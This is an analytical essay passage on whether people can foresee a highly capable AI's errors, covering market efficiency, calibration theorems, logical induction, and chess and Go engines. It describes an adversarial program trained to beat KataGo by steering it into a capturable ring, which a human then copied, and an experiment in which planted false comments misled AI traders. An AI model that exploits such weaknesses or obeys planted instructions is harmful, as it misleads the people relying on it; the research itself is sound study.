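In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that prices cannot stay perfectly efficient. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could earn anything by doing research. But prices reflect information only because people pay to find it and then trade on it. As Simonian explains, markets must therefore settle at a level of mispricing just large enough to repay the cost of research.

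Economists usually explain why research stays profitable by assuming that some people, called "noise traders", buy and sell for reasons unrelated to a share's value. Their trades also move the price, so other people can't work out exactly what the researchers found from the price alone. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) offers a model that replaces noise traders with different assumptions about traders' attitudes to risk. In this model, prices reveal only part of what informed traders know, so research stays profitable.

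A single AI doesn't have this problem in its original form, because nobody else can take away the benefit of its research. But thinking still takes computing time, so a sensible AI will leave an error alone if finding it would take more computing time than the correction is worth.

The paradox may apply more directly to the people around the AI. If they all adopted its estimates because they couldn't improve on them, few would pay for independent measurements. An AI that relied on such measurements would then have less to learn from, and its estimates could become easier to improve on.

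Some errors persist even though traders know about them. Suppose a fund is sure that a $50 share is worth only $30, and sells it short. Enthusiastic buyers then push the price up to $80, leaving the fund with a paper loss of $30 a share. Its clients see the loss and withdraw their money, so the fund has to buy the shares back at $80 and take the loss, even if the price later falls to $30 as it predicted. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage, where arbitrage means trading to profit from a mispricing. McLean and Pontiff mention the strained relationship between funds and their clients, which Shleifer and Vishny analysed in 1997, along with trading costs and the risks specific to individual shares.

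An AI doesn't need clients' money to correct an error, but other obstacles can keep the error in place. A trader who corrects a price changes it for everyone, whereas after a user corrects a chatbot, the next user normally gets the old answer unless the developer retrains the model or gives it the correction in some other way. Thousands of people could know about the same error while the developer works on more urgent problems.

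### What a market has that a single mind lacks

Traders who are wrong about a share don't need to realize it for the price to be corrected, because other people can notice and trade against them. Prices can therefore be hard to beat even if every trader has predictable biases, as long as enough people with money are looking for those biases. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves stress that markets combine many people's knowledge far better than a majority vote would. The success of markets is thus good evidence that a group of fallible people can produce estimates that most of us can't improve on, but much weaker evidence that one very intelligent mind would find its own mistakes.

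The corrections an AI gets from others depend on how its answers are scored. Developers train a language model to predict the next word of a text, and the training program measures the model's error by comparing each prediction with the actual word. They can also reward it for writing computer code that passes tests. But nobody has an answer key for the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, or for what would have happened if a war had ended differently. If the people who grade such answers share a mistaken belief, training may teach it to the AI, and outsiders who know better could then predict the AI's errors.

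On questions without reliable scoring, an AI has to find its own corrections by checking its estimates against new evidence, reading its critics and testing its assumptions. A superintelligence might do this extremely well. The argument for this is that it could follow any reasoning we can, and the comparison with the stock market adds little support. Even in markets, economists mostly trust prices for heavily traded assets over short periods, where feedback comes quickly.

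At least one difference favours the AI. A market corrects only errors that somebody can profit from, whereas an AI that overestimated a house's value could correct its estimate even if nobody profited.

### Whether AI traders keep opinions diverse

Accurate prices depend on traders making different mistakes, because shared mistakes don't cancel out. Simonian worries that investors are converging on similar AI models and that this will make prices more fragile. He presents no new data, but several experiments in 2026 tested parts of his argument.

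Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, bet against each other on the answers to factual questions. The copies tended to be wrong about the same questions, with a correlation of 0.70 between their errors. The number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth is

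N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. For ten copies this gives about 1.4. Adding more copies hardly helps, since at this correlation even an infinite number would be worth only 1/0.70, or about 1.43. The market of ten chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% that one copy managed alone. Mixing different models brought the correlation down to 0.40, which makes ten forecasters worth about 2.2.

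Much of the similarity came from training models to give answers that people prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a version almost nine times as large. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that their questions, which were about common misconceptions, may exaggerate the effect.

More capable models may be more alike even when different companies make them. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading situations and compared the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value did not explain. This part was more similar between more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. Seven models form only 21 pairs, so this result is suggestive at best.

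They also simulated a market in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, prices became more accurate as more of them joined. Then every AI trader received comments claiming that the stated value of the share was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. In a market with only AI traders, the pricing error rose to five to seven times that of the random traders. Anyone who knew that the comments were false could have predicted that the price would be too low. The test partly measured obedience, since the comments included instructions, but it shows how a shared source can push many traders' errors in the same direction.

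AI traders also have trouble combining what they know. Galanis gave each of three AI traders some clues to a yes-or-no question that all the clues together would settle. In the two easier versions, the typical final price implied near certainty in the right answer. In the hardest, which required several steps of reasoning about what the others knew, it implied only a 50% chance. In April 2026 Galanis repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the best models but since overtaken. These models did better on the three easier versions but not on the hardest, although they were less often confidently wrong. People reach a similar limit in comparable experiments.

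Other comparisons with people are mixed. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), markets of AI traders were worse than human ones at reaching the price that balances supply and demand. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that some models created price bubbles by making a shared mistake, much as people do in the laboratory, while others did not. Even copies of the same model made noticeably different predictions.

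These experiments are also relevant to the suggestion that a superintelligence could work through cooperative copies of itself. The copies could share everything they know and divide up the search for errors, but adding more copies would do little to expose an error caused by an assumption they all share.

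## Mathematical results on when a weaker observer can foresee a predictor's errors

No lead in accuracy is large enough by itself to stop people from foreseeing an AI's errors. Suppose an unknown quantity T is the sum of two independent parts:

T = a + h

Both parts of T, a and h, average zero. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is 9 for a and 1 for h. An AI observes only a, so its best estimate of T is a. A human observes only h, and so answers h. The AI's error is then h, with a mean squared error of 1, and the human's error is a, with a mean squared error of 9. The AI is much more accurate, yet the human knows the AI's error exactly. If h is 1.2, the human knows that the AI's answer will be 1.2 too low before hearing it.

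Raising the variance of a to nine million would make the human's own estimates nearly useless, but the human would still know the AI's error exactly. Telling the AI h removes the human's advantage, because the AI then answers a + h, which is correct. In a more realistic version, T has a third part that neither of them observes. An AI that knows a and h still gets T wrong, but the human can no longer predict the direction of the error, so the AI is efficient relative to the human.

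People can also foresee errors when they have only a worse measurement of the same thing. Suppose the AI and the human each measure a distance, with independent errors whose variances are again 1 and 9, and nobody knows anything else about the distance. The best combined estimate weights the AI's reading 90% and the human's 10%, which lowers the mean squared error from 1 to 0.9. If the human's reading is 5 units higher than the AI's, the AI's reading is too low by half a unit on average. The AI is not efficient relative to this human until it takes the human's reading into account.

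Accuracy does limit how much anyone can gain from such corrections. If m is the error that an observer expects, given the AI's estimate x and everything else the observer knows, the AI's mean squared error splits into two parts:

E[(T − x)²] = E[m²] + E[(T − x − m)²]

If the observer corrects the estimate by m, only the second part remains. The first, foreseeable part is all of the AI's error in the first example (1 = 1 + 0) and a tenth of it in the second (1 = 0.1 + 0.9). Neither part can be negative, so the foreseeable part is never larger than the total error. As an AI's errors shrink, people therefore have less to correct, even if they can always tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

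### Why a rational reasoner cannot foresee its own revisions

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that a good reasoner has already made every revision it can foresee. This is provably true of an ideal reasoner, whose expected future estimate equals its present one (the martingale property).

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has a disease, and orders a test that detects 90% of real cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. A positive result has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, and would raise the doctor's estimate to 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. A negative result has a probability of 74%, and would lower the estimate to 0.02/0.74, or about 3%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.18 + 0.02 = 20%, the same as the doctor's original estimate. The doctor can foresee that the estimate is more likely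 to fall than rise, but a rise would be enough larger than a fall to make the expected change zero.

The general proof is short. Let j stand for each thing the new evidence might show, and t for each value that T might have. The average future estimate is

Σ P(j) E[T | j] = Σ Σ t P(j) P(t | j) = Σ t P(t) = E[T]

The middle step works because P(j) P(t | j) is the joint probability of t and j, and summing it over every j gives the probability of t. If the new evidence reveals T itself, the future estimate equals the true value, so the property means that the reasoner expects its present error to average zero.

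This makes an ideal reasoner efficient only relative to itself. A nurse who has already seen the test result knows which way the doctor's estimate will move. The averages also use the reasoner's own probabilities, which may be inaccurate. The program whose only hypotheses were a fair coin and a 60% coin satisfies the martingale property, but its forecasts for the 90% coin are predictably too low.

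### Two meanings of "unbiased"

Statisticians usually call an estimate x of a quantity T unbiased if

E[x | T] = T

This means that whatever the truth is, the estimates average out to it. Epistemic efficiency requires something different:

E[T | x] = x

Here, whatever the estimate is, the truth averages out to it. An estimator can meet either condition and badly fail the other.

Suppose a company is choosing between ten projects that are all worth zero. Its estimates of their values are unbiased, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The company picks the project with the highest estimate, which averages about 1.54. Anyone who knows how the company chose can foresee that this estimate is too high, without knowing anything about the projects. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

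The company can correct for this by pulling its estimates towards the average. Suppose the true values also vary, with a variance of 1. Then half the variation in the company's estimates is noise, and the best guess at a project's value is half its estimate. The highest of the ten estimates now averages 2.18, while the project with that estimate is worth 1.09 on average. If the company halves all its estimates, it picks the same project and is no longer disappointed on average.

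The halved estimates are biased in the statistical sense, since projects worth 2 get an average estimate of 1. An auditor who sorts an efficient AI's past estimates by outcome will therefore find that the AI underestimated the highest values and overestimated the lowest. This pattern is not a fault, because nobody knew beforehand which values would be the highest. To find a fault, the auditor has to sort the estimates by something people could have known at the time, such as the estimates themselves.

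The curse also affects auditors. An auditor who searches a thousand of an AI's estimates for the one furthest from their own will tend to find a question on which their own estimate was unusually bad. In the example of the two distance measurements, the human's error accounts, on average, for nine-tenths of any gap between the readings.

### Why minimizing loss removes patterns from errors

The closest formal support for Yudkowsky's claim comes from research on fairness in machine learning. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that when a neural network predicts as well as its size allows, a much smaller network usually can't find any large pattern in its errors.

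In their setting, each case consists of some inputs z, such as a patient's medical record, and an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The predictor's forecast is f(z), a probability. Its loss, L(f), is its expected Brier score. An auditor is a function c that takes the inputs and the forecast and returns a number between −1 and 1. The strength of the pattern it finds is

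β = E[c(z, f(z)) · (y − f(z))]

For example, if an auditor returns 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, β is the average error for smokers multiplied by their share of all patients. A predictor is multicalibrated to within γ, relative to a class of auditors, if β is between −γ and γ for every auditor in the class. This requirement is more practical than the original formula for efficiency because it includes only the checks that the auditors can carry out.

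The proof starts from a lemma: anyone who finds a pattern of strength β can use it to reduce the loss by at least β². To do so, they add βc to every forecast. The new loss is

E[(y − f − βc)²] = L(f) − 2β E[c(y − f)] + β² E[c²] = L(f) − 2β² + β² E[c²]

Since c lies between −1 and 1, c² is at most 1, and the new loss is at most L(f) − β². Some of the new forecasts may fall below 0 or above 1. Moving those to whichever of 0 or 1 is nearer brings them closer to every possible outcome, so it can only reduce the loss further.

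Suppose a predictor gives a 60% chance of rain on half of all days, and it rains on 80% of those days. For an auditor that returns 1 on those days and 0 on the others, β = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Adding 0.1 raises the forecast on those days to 70%, which lowers their average loss from 0.20 to 0.17. Over all days, the average loss falls by 0.015, more than the guaranteed 0.01. Raising the forecast to 80% would lower the overall loss by 0.02.

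Now suppose the predictor is a neural network with n nodes (the simple units that such a network connects) and the auditor is a network with k nodes. A single network can contain both and add the correction to the forecast. It needs two more nodes to keep the result between 0 and 1, for a total of n + k + 2. By the lemma, its loss is at least β² lower than the predictor's.

Write OPT(n) for the lowest loss that any network with n nodes can achieve, and suppose the original network comes within ε of it. The combined network can't do better than the best network of its own size, so

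β² ≤ ε + OPT(n) − OPT(n + k + 2)

An auditor can therefore find a strong pattern only if the original network falls well short of the best for its size, or if k + 2 extra nodes would substantially lower the best achievable loss. If the extra nodes would lower that loss by at most α, then β is at most √(α + ε).

Extra nodes can't keep lowering the loss by much, because it starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 0. If the network grows in steps of k + 2 nodes, the lowest possible loss can drop by more than α at most 1/α times. There are k + 2 possible starting points for such a series of steps, so adding k + 2 nodes reduces the lowest possible loss by more than α for at most (k + 2)/α network sizes. The full theorem is therefore that, for any k and α, and for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, every n-node network within ε of the lowest possible loss is multicalibrated to within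 √(α + ε) relative to all k-node auditors.

For auditors with 1,000 nodes and α = 0.0001, at most about ten million network sizes are exceptions, or 1% of all sizes up to a billion. At any other size, a network with the lowest possible loss leaves no pattern stronger than 0.01 in its errors that these auditors could detect.

Błasiok and colleagues could not show whether neural networks have that many exceptional sizes, but they found that a simpler kind of predictor, which can use only a limited number of yes-or-no inputs, does. In their example, the outcome is the majority value of the inputs, and an auditor that reads k inputs the predictor has ignored can partly foresee its errors. The number of exceptional sizes is at least about a sixtieth of the maximum that the theorem allows. Developers could avoid exceptional sizes altogether by training networks to minimize the loss plus a small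 penalty for each node. At the minimum, k + 2 more nodes cannot lower the loss by more than the penalty they add, because otherwise the minimum would be at a larger size.

The proof closely follows the five-step argument about superintelligence. A larger network can use the auditor's reasoning because it can contain a copy of it. A network that could correct a strong pattern in its errors but didn't would usually not have the lowest loss for its size, so minimizing the loss usually leads to the correction. This doesn't work for every kind of predictor. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Even the version with the lowest loss can be miscalibrated, because its formula can't represent the correction.

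### Where the theorem stops

The theorem applies to networks with nearly the best achievable loss, and nobody knows how close real training comes to that. Błasiok and colleagues call their model "highly unrealistic" because it assumes unlimited data and computing power. Because of the square root, if training leaves the loss just 0.01 above the best achievable, the theorem allows a pattern of strength 0.1, as strong as the one in the rain example. The result also holds for other losses that reward honest probabilities, including the logarithmic one that developers use to train language models.

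The theorem gives little protection in rare cases, because a pattern's strength is the average error multiplied by the group's share of all cases. A limit of 0.01 allows an average error of 10 percentage points on a tenth of cases, or completely wrong forecasts on a hundredth. A network could therefore miss every case of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand and still satisfy the theorem, even if a specialist in that disease noticed the errors.

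All the averages are over the cases that the network was trained to predict. A network trained on one country's hospital records could have no detectable pattern in its errors there but a large pattern in its errors in another country. Most questions people would want to ask a superintelligence, such as what a new technology will do, are unlike any collection of past cases.

The auditors also see the same inputs as the network. In the first example of this section, the human had a different input, h, and training on a alone could not have removed the resulting pattern. The theorem therefore covers people who try to reason better than the AI from the same evidence, but not people with private information.

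It is also unclear how large a network would have to be to imitate a human expert acting as auditor, and Błasiok and colleagues offer no guidance on choosing k. If it took 100 billion nodes, then for α = 0.0001 there could be 10¹⁵ exceptional sizes, enough to cover the size of every network that exists today.

Finally, the theorem treats the recorded outcomes as the truth. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, but doctors miss a fifth of these cases. A network trained on the doctors' records will predict an average risk of 8%. No auditor that relies on the same records will find anything wrong, but anyone who knows about the missed diagnoses can tell the forecasts are too low.

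Auditors can sometimes get around this problem. Futami and Ishida (2026) write in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* that earlier methods for measuring and correcting multicalibration all assume correct labels. Their method needs only some knowledge of how the labels are flawed. Suppose a hospital knows that 10% of its patients have a disease, and it has a representative sample of confirmed cases, of whom 30% smoke. Then 3% of all patients must be smokers with the disease. If the network's forecasts imply only 2%, the hospital can tell that they are too low for smokers without knowing which of its other patients are ill. In Futami and Ishida's experiments, predictors trained on incomplete labels were often less well calibrated, and this kind of check could help correct them.

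### Beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

Ordinary probability theory has trouble describing a reasoner that has all the relevant facts but hasn't yet worked out what they imply. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the theory requires a perfectly rational reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, including Soares, proposed a standard that a reasoner with limited time can meet. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

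Their standard treats beliefs as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner that gives a statement a 75% chance must be willing to buy or sell its share for 75 cents. A slow process keeps publishing newly proved theorems. The traders are computer programs that read the prices each day and place orders. They must be efficient, meaning that their computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

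A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem is published, the trader risks 50 cents a day. After that, each new share brings a guaranteed profit of 50 cents, so the trader's total profit grows without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

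Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders and, each day, finds prices at which the traders' combined orders can earn at most a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true. This resembles the better defence of Yudkowsky's argument, in which the AI learns how much weight each of its critics deserves rather than outdoing them at everything.

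Several results close to epistemic efficiency follow. For example, if no quick method can predict the far digits of π, a logical inductor learns to give each one a 10% chance of being a 7. Each probability is wrong, in the sense that the digit either is a 7 or isn't, but nobody with similar computing power can say which ones are too low.

More generally, any quick rule, including one that uses the prices themselves, can pick infinitely many statements from any sequence of provable or disprovable statements that a program can generate quickly. If the average gap between price and truth for the chosen statements converges, it converges to zero. In the long run, the inductor's prices are also consistent with what it expects its later prices to be, which is an approximate version of the martingale property. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short version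 of the work, describes this as the inductor's strong trust in its own reasoning.

The average gap need not converge if the statements are linked. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence divided into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, in which the truth of every statement in a block depends on whether a single far digit of π is even. A reasoner that can't compute these digits should give every statement a 50% chance. But after a block of a billion true statements, its record will look terrible because all billion forecasts were too low. Similarly, an AI's thousand forecasts about the effects of one election can all miss in the same direction even when no one could have foreseen it. An auditor should count such forecasts as closer to one error than a thousand.

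Logical inductors can also handle a case like that of the man who decides to raise his hand only if the announced probability is below 50%. Their version of the case is a statement that is true only if its own price on a given day is below 50 cents. The prices of such statements approach 50 cents, and come so close that the traders can't tell which side of 50 they are on, because Garrabrant and colleagues do not let traders react sharply to tiny differences in price. An observer who could read the price with perfect precision would still know whether it was too high or too low.

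These guarantees hold only in the long run. A trader that makes a million dollars from the reasoner's mistakes and never earns anything again has not exploited the market, since its gains have a limit. A logical inductor can therefore make any finite number of foreseeable errors, and there is no useful bound on how long it takes to stop. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" and acknowledge that it uses its resources inefficiently and does not decide what to think about. The algorithm shows that an unexploitable reasoner is possible without unlimited computing power, but it says very little about whether to trust an AI's estimate next week.

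### An estimator that cannot predict its own errors

Christiano, who had told Yudkowsky that few arguments depend on efficiency, later tried with colleagues to define a similar property for mathematical estimates. They did most of this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organization he founded. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) start from what they call the principle of unpredictable errors: an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

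Their estimator, G, is a hypothetical program that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments about it, Π, and returns an estimate, G(Y | Π). G has to weigh these arguments but does not need to find its own. In their example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Given no calculations, G should estimate each of the 20 digits as 4.5, for a total of 90. An argument showing that the first digit is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5, and one showing that the second is 4 should bring it back to 90. The true total is 78, so the first estimate was 12 too high, but G could not have foreseen this.

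The simplest way to write the principle is

G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0

so that G's own estimate of its error is always zero. Christiano and colleagues also give a version that resembles the martingale property, in which G's estimate of what it would answer after seeing more arguments must equal its present answer. A stronger version requires that none of G's other estimates from the same arguments, or from some of them, help to predict its error.

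G could meet these conditions by cheating. It could recognize questions about its own future answers and repeat its present answer, much as a person could pass a test for bias by always saying they have none. The conditions also refer to G's own program, so they give little guidance on how G should answer an ordinary question.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing G's own estimate of its errors with the actual average of those errors over many expressions, a condition they call accuracy. It is closely related to multicalibration, with simple estimates of Y serving as the auditors. For each such estimate X, G's errors must be uncorrelated with X, so that adding a multiple of X to G's answers cannot improve them. Linear regression is a standard way to achieve this. It combines the simple estimates using the weights that minimize the average squared error.

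The first barrier is that finding the weights can take too long. For one natural problem, which involves the average product of many related random quantities, Christiano and colleagues proved that computing the weights for just two simple estimates is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logical puzzle, for which no fast method is known. They could approximate the weights quickly in some cases, but not when the two estimates are nearly identical. This suggests that a very capable mind might understand every argument people have and still fall short of efficiency, because it can't work out how much weight to give each argument when combining them. However, people trying to correct its answer would face the same difficulty.

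The second barrier comes from the permanent, a number computed from a square grid of numbers. Each way of choosing one number from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For a grid with 100 rows, the sum has more than 10¹⁵⁷ products, and no fast exact method for computing it is known.

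There are quick ways to estimate it, however. One uses only the total of all the numbers in the grid, and ignores the rule that the chosen numbers must come from different rows and columns. For the small grid it gives 12.5. Another uses the total of each row, so it takes account of the rule about rows, and gives 10.5. A third does the same for columns and gives 12. A natural way to combine them is to start with 12.5 and correct it once for the rows and once for the columns:

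12.5 × (10.5/12.5) × (12/12.5) = 10.08

This is very close to the true value of 10. But as far as Christiano and colleagues know, this method of combining the estimates does not satisfy their accuracy condition over any natural collection of grids. Linear regression does satisfy it, but sometimes gives absurd answers. For a three-by-three grid containing a single 1 and eight 0s, it gives a negative number, even though a sum of products of 0s and 1s cannot be negative. A program could avoid this by giving the same fixed answer for every grid with no negative entries, but then its answer for those grids would not depend on the arguments it was supposed to weigh.

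The accuracy condition thus rules out a sensible estimator and allows a strange one. Christiano and colleagues also object that the choice of expressions to average over seems arbitrary. The same objection applies to testing a superintelligence. Whether its estimate for a star is biased on average depends on whether the average covers stars of the same type, all stars, or every physical quantity anyone has asked about.

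They concluded that accuracy was not a good enough substitute for the original principle, and they had no other satisfactory definition. They still thought that a good estimator, if one exists, should have some precise property of this kind. ARC summarized the work in October 2024, after spending most of that year on a different approach, which models the statistics of a neural network's internal activity.

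Even a satisfactory definition would not solve the problem of cherry-picked arguments. Suppose Y is the sum of many positive and negative terms, and someone gives G a calculation of all the positive terms and none of the negative ones. If G adds up what it receives, its answer will be far too high, and whoever chose the arguments will know that. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether G should have to notice the selection. An AI that learns about the world from what people choose to tell it has the same weakness, and those people may be able to foresee its errors even if nobody else can.

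## Chess and Go programs: superhuman systems whose mistakes people can sometimes foresee

Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano named game-playing programs, along with market prices, as a precedent for efficiency. The programs make a good test because they play far better than people, and a game's result eventually shows who misjudged it. During a game, a program estimates its chance of winning and chooses moves, so we can ask whether its estimates are epistemically efficient and its moves instrumentally efficient.

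### How far ahead chess engines are

About a decade ago, Arbital said that chess engines were not yet good enough for us to assume that every apparent mistake was secretly clever. If Anyone Builds It describes Stockfish's moves as efficient relative to "our" chess abilities. The two statements are compatible if "our" refers to ordinary readers, but they leave open whether today's best players can still foresee an engine's mistakes.

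The book's supplement also suggests measuring a lead in ability by how many pieces the stronger player can give up and still win. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put humans back ahead when a computer first beat the world champion in 1997. The handicap needed has since grown to about 2.4 pawns.

In fast games it is much larger. Volunteers have developed versions of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero that specialize in playing with pieces missing. The results below come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run these versions, and from two reports by the Leela project, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

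| Leela's handicap | Time limit | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | A few minutes | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | A few minutes | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | A few minutes | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Queen, for one of the opponent's knights | A few minutes | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 20–14 |
| Rook | 90 minutes | Strong club players and masters | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

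People need much less help when they have time to think. Kaufman estimates that with 90 minutes each, an international master rated about 2400 would be an even match for Leela playing without a rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would be an even match for Leela playing without a knight. The world's best players are rated around 2800, so on this estimate they should win with an extra knight, which Kaufman values at three pawns. That is consistent with the figure of 2.4 pawns.

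A handicap measures how much stronger the engine is, but people might still foresee some of its mistakes. Leela plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the handicap, so it often allows a draw by repetition while it is still behind. Anyone who knows this can expect Leela to underrate its chances against a weaker player. Players in the queen-for-knight challenge found draws by repetition fairly easy to get. Kaufman says weaker players take these draws while stronger ones play on, though the Jerusalem results don't clearly show this. Titled players there drew five of their 17 games at rook odds, and the others drew three of 14.

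People may also be able to foresee mistakes in the opening. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a player's win with an old gambit against the version of Leela that starts without a knight. This version's first moves are easier to anticipate because it follows standard opening theory, unlike the versions that start without a queen or a rook.

Other moves only look like mistakes. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in handicap games, creating tension matters much more than playing the best moves. The engine often has to accept an even worse position, for example by sacrificing a couple more pawns. A grandmaster may be right that such a sacrifice weakens Leela's position but wrong to call it a mistake, because the complications make a human error more likely. In Jerusalem, nobody won a game at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by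 Stockfish.

People still contribute to Leela's play before the game starts. Kaufman updates its opening book (a store of prepared first moves), chooses a neural network for each handicap and tunes the search settings. A person working with an engine can therefore improve on its default choices, but Kaufman does this by testing alternatives and doesn't need to see better moves than Leela during a game.

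### A drawn position that looks hopeless

The clearest foreseeable errors in chess concern fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can keep the stronger side out forever. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a paper on making chess programs more creative, includes a famous example by the physicist Roger Penrose. Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and it is White's move:

```
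8  . . . . . . . .
7  p . . . . . . .
6  k p P . . . . .
5  q r p . b . . .
4  r p P . . b . .
3  p P . . . . b .
2  P . . . K . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White has a king (K) and four pawns. Black has a queen (q), two rooks (r), three bishops (b) and five pawns. Black is 29 points ahead on the usual count of nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop and one for a pawn.

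The position is still a draw. Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind their own pawns, which are stuck too. Black's king can't escape through b7, because the white pawn on c6 guards that square. Only the bishops can move, and all three are confined to dark squares. White's king and pawns are all on light squares, so the bishops can't attack them. White only has to keep moving the king between light squares and avoid capturing a rook, because that would let Black's other pieces out. After fifty moves by each side with no capture or pawn move, either player can claim a draw.

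An engine looks ahead a limited number of moves and scores the positions it reaches. Black is still far ahead in material in all of them, so the score can stay strongly in Black's favour even though Black can't make progress. *Diversifying AI* reports that Stockfish failed to recognize the draw in a variant with four black pawns in place of two of the bishops. It suggests that engines may misjudge positions once the material difference passes some threshold. The result is from 2023, and later versions of Stockfish may score the variant correctly.

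Someone who recognizes a fortress can tell that such a score is too favourable to the stronger side, even if they calculate far less well than Stockfish. They can predict the direction of the error, but the error need not lead to a bad move. Here almost any king move holds the draw. The error does more harm earlier in a game, if an engine gives up a real win to reach a fortress that it scores as winning.

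### How a weak program beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines, and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and KataGo searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure the size of this search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. KataGo needs only about 64 visits per move to play at a superhuman level.

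Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, the adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary started with random moves and practised only against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with weaker ones. It could query KataGo's network on any position, which helped it predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's inner workings.

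Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo, and the adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy with a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a second adversary with 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training had used.

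The second adversary won all 1,048 games against this protected KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when it used 4,096 visits. KataGo's losses fell only slowly as it searched more. With ten million visits, which would take over an hour a move on a high-end home computer, the unprotected KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. An observer who sees the ring and understands the plan can tell that KataGo's estimate is far too high.

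Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned the method from records of the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. A human professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone. Others have since beaten several leading Go programs in the same way. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* calls the games shocking, and the post's writer had assumed that no human could repeat what the adversary did. In the games, KataGo reaches positions that a weak human player could easily win, and then loses.

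People had already noticed the underlying weakness. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, David Wu (posting as lightvector), dates its discovery to about 2020 or 2021. He also found it in other Go programs he tested. But Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used it to win, although professionals had been analysing games with KataGo for years. A person could find the misjudgement by hand, but it took a machine search to find a reliable way to steer KataGo into it.

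According to Arbital, people can no longer detect flaws in a 2015 chess engine "without machine assistance", and the KataGo case shows why that qualification matters. Before the adversary existed, even strong players had little hope of foreseeing KataGo's worst errors during a game. Players who later studied the adversary's games could foresee these errors unaided, against the same version of KataGo. A system can thus lose its efficiency relative to people without changing, because people learn something new about it.

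### Attempts to train the weakness away

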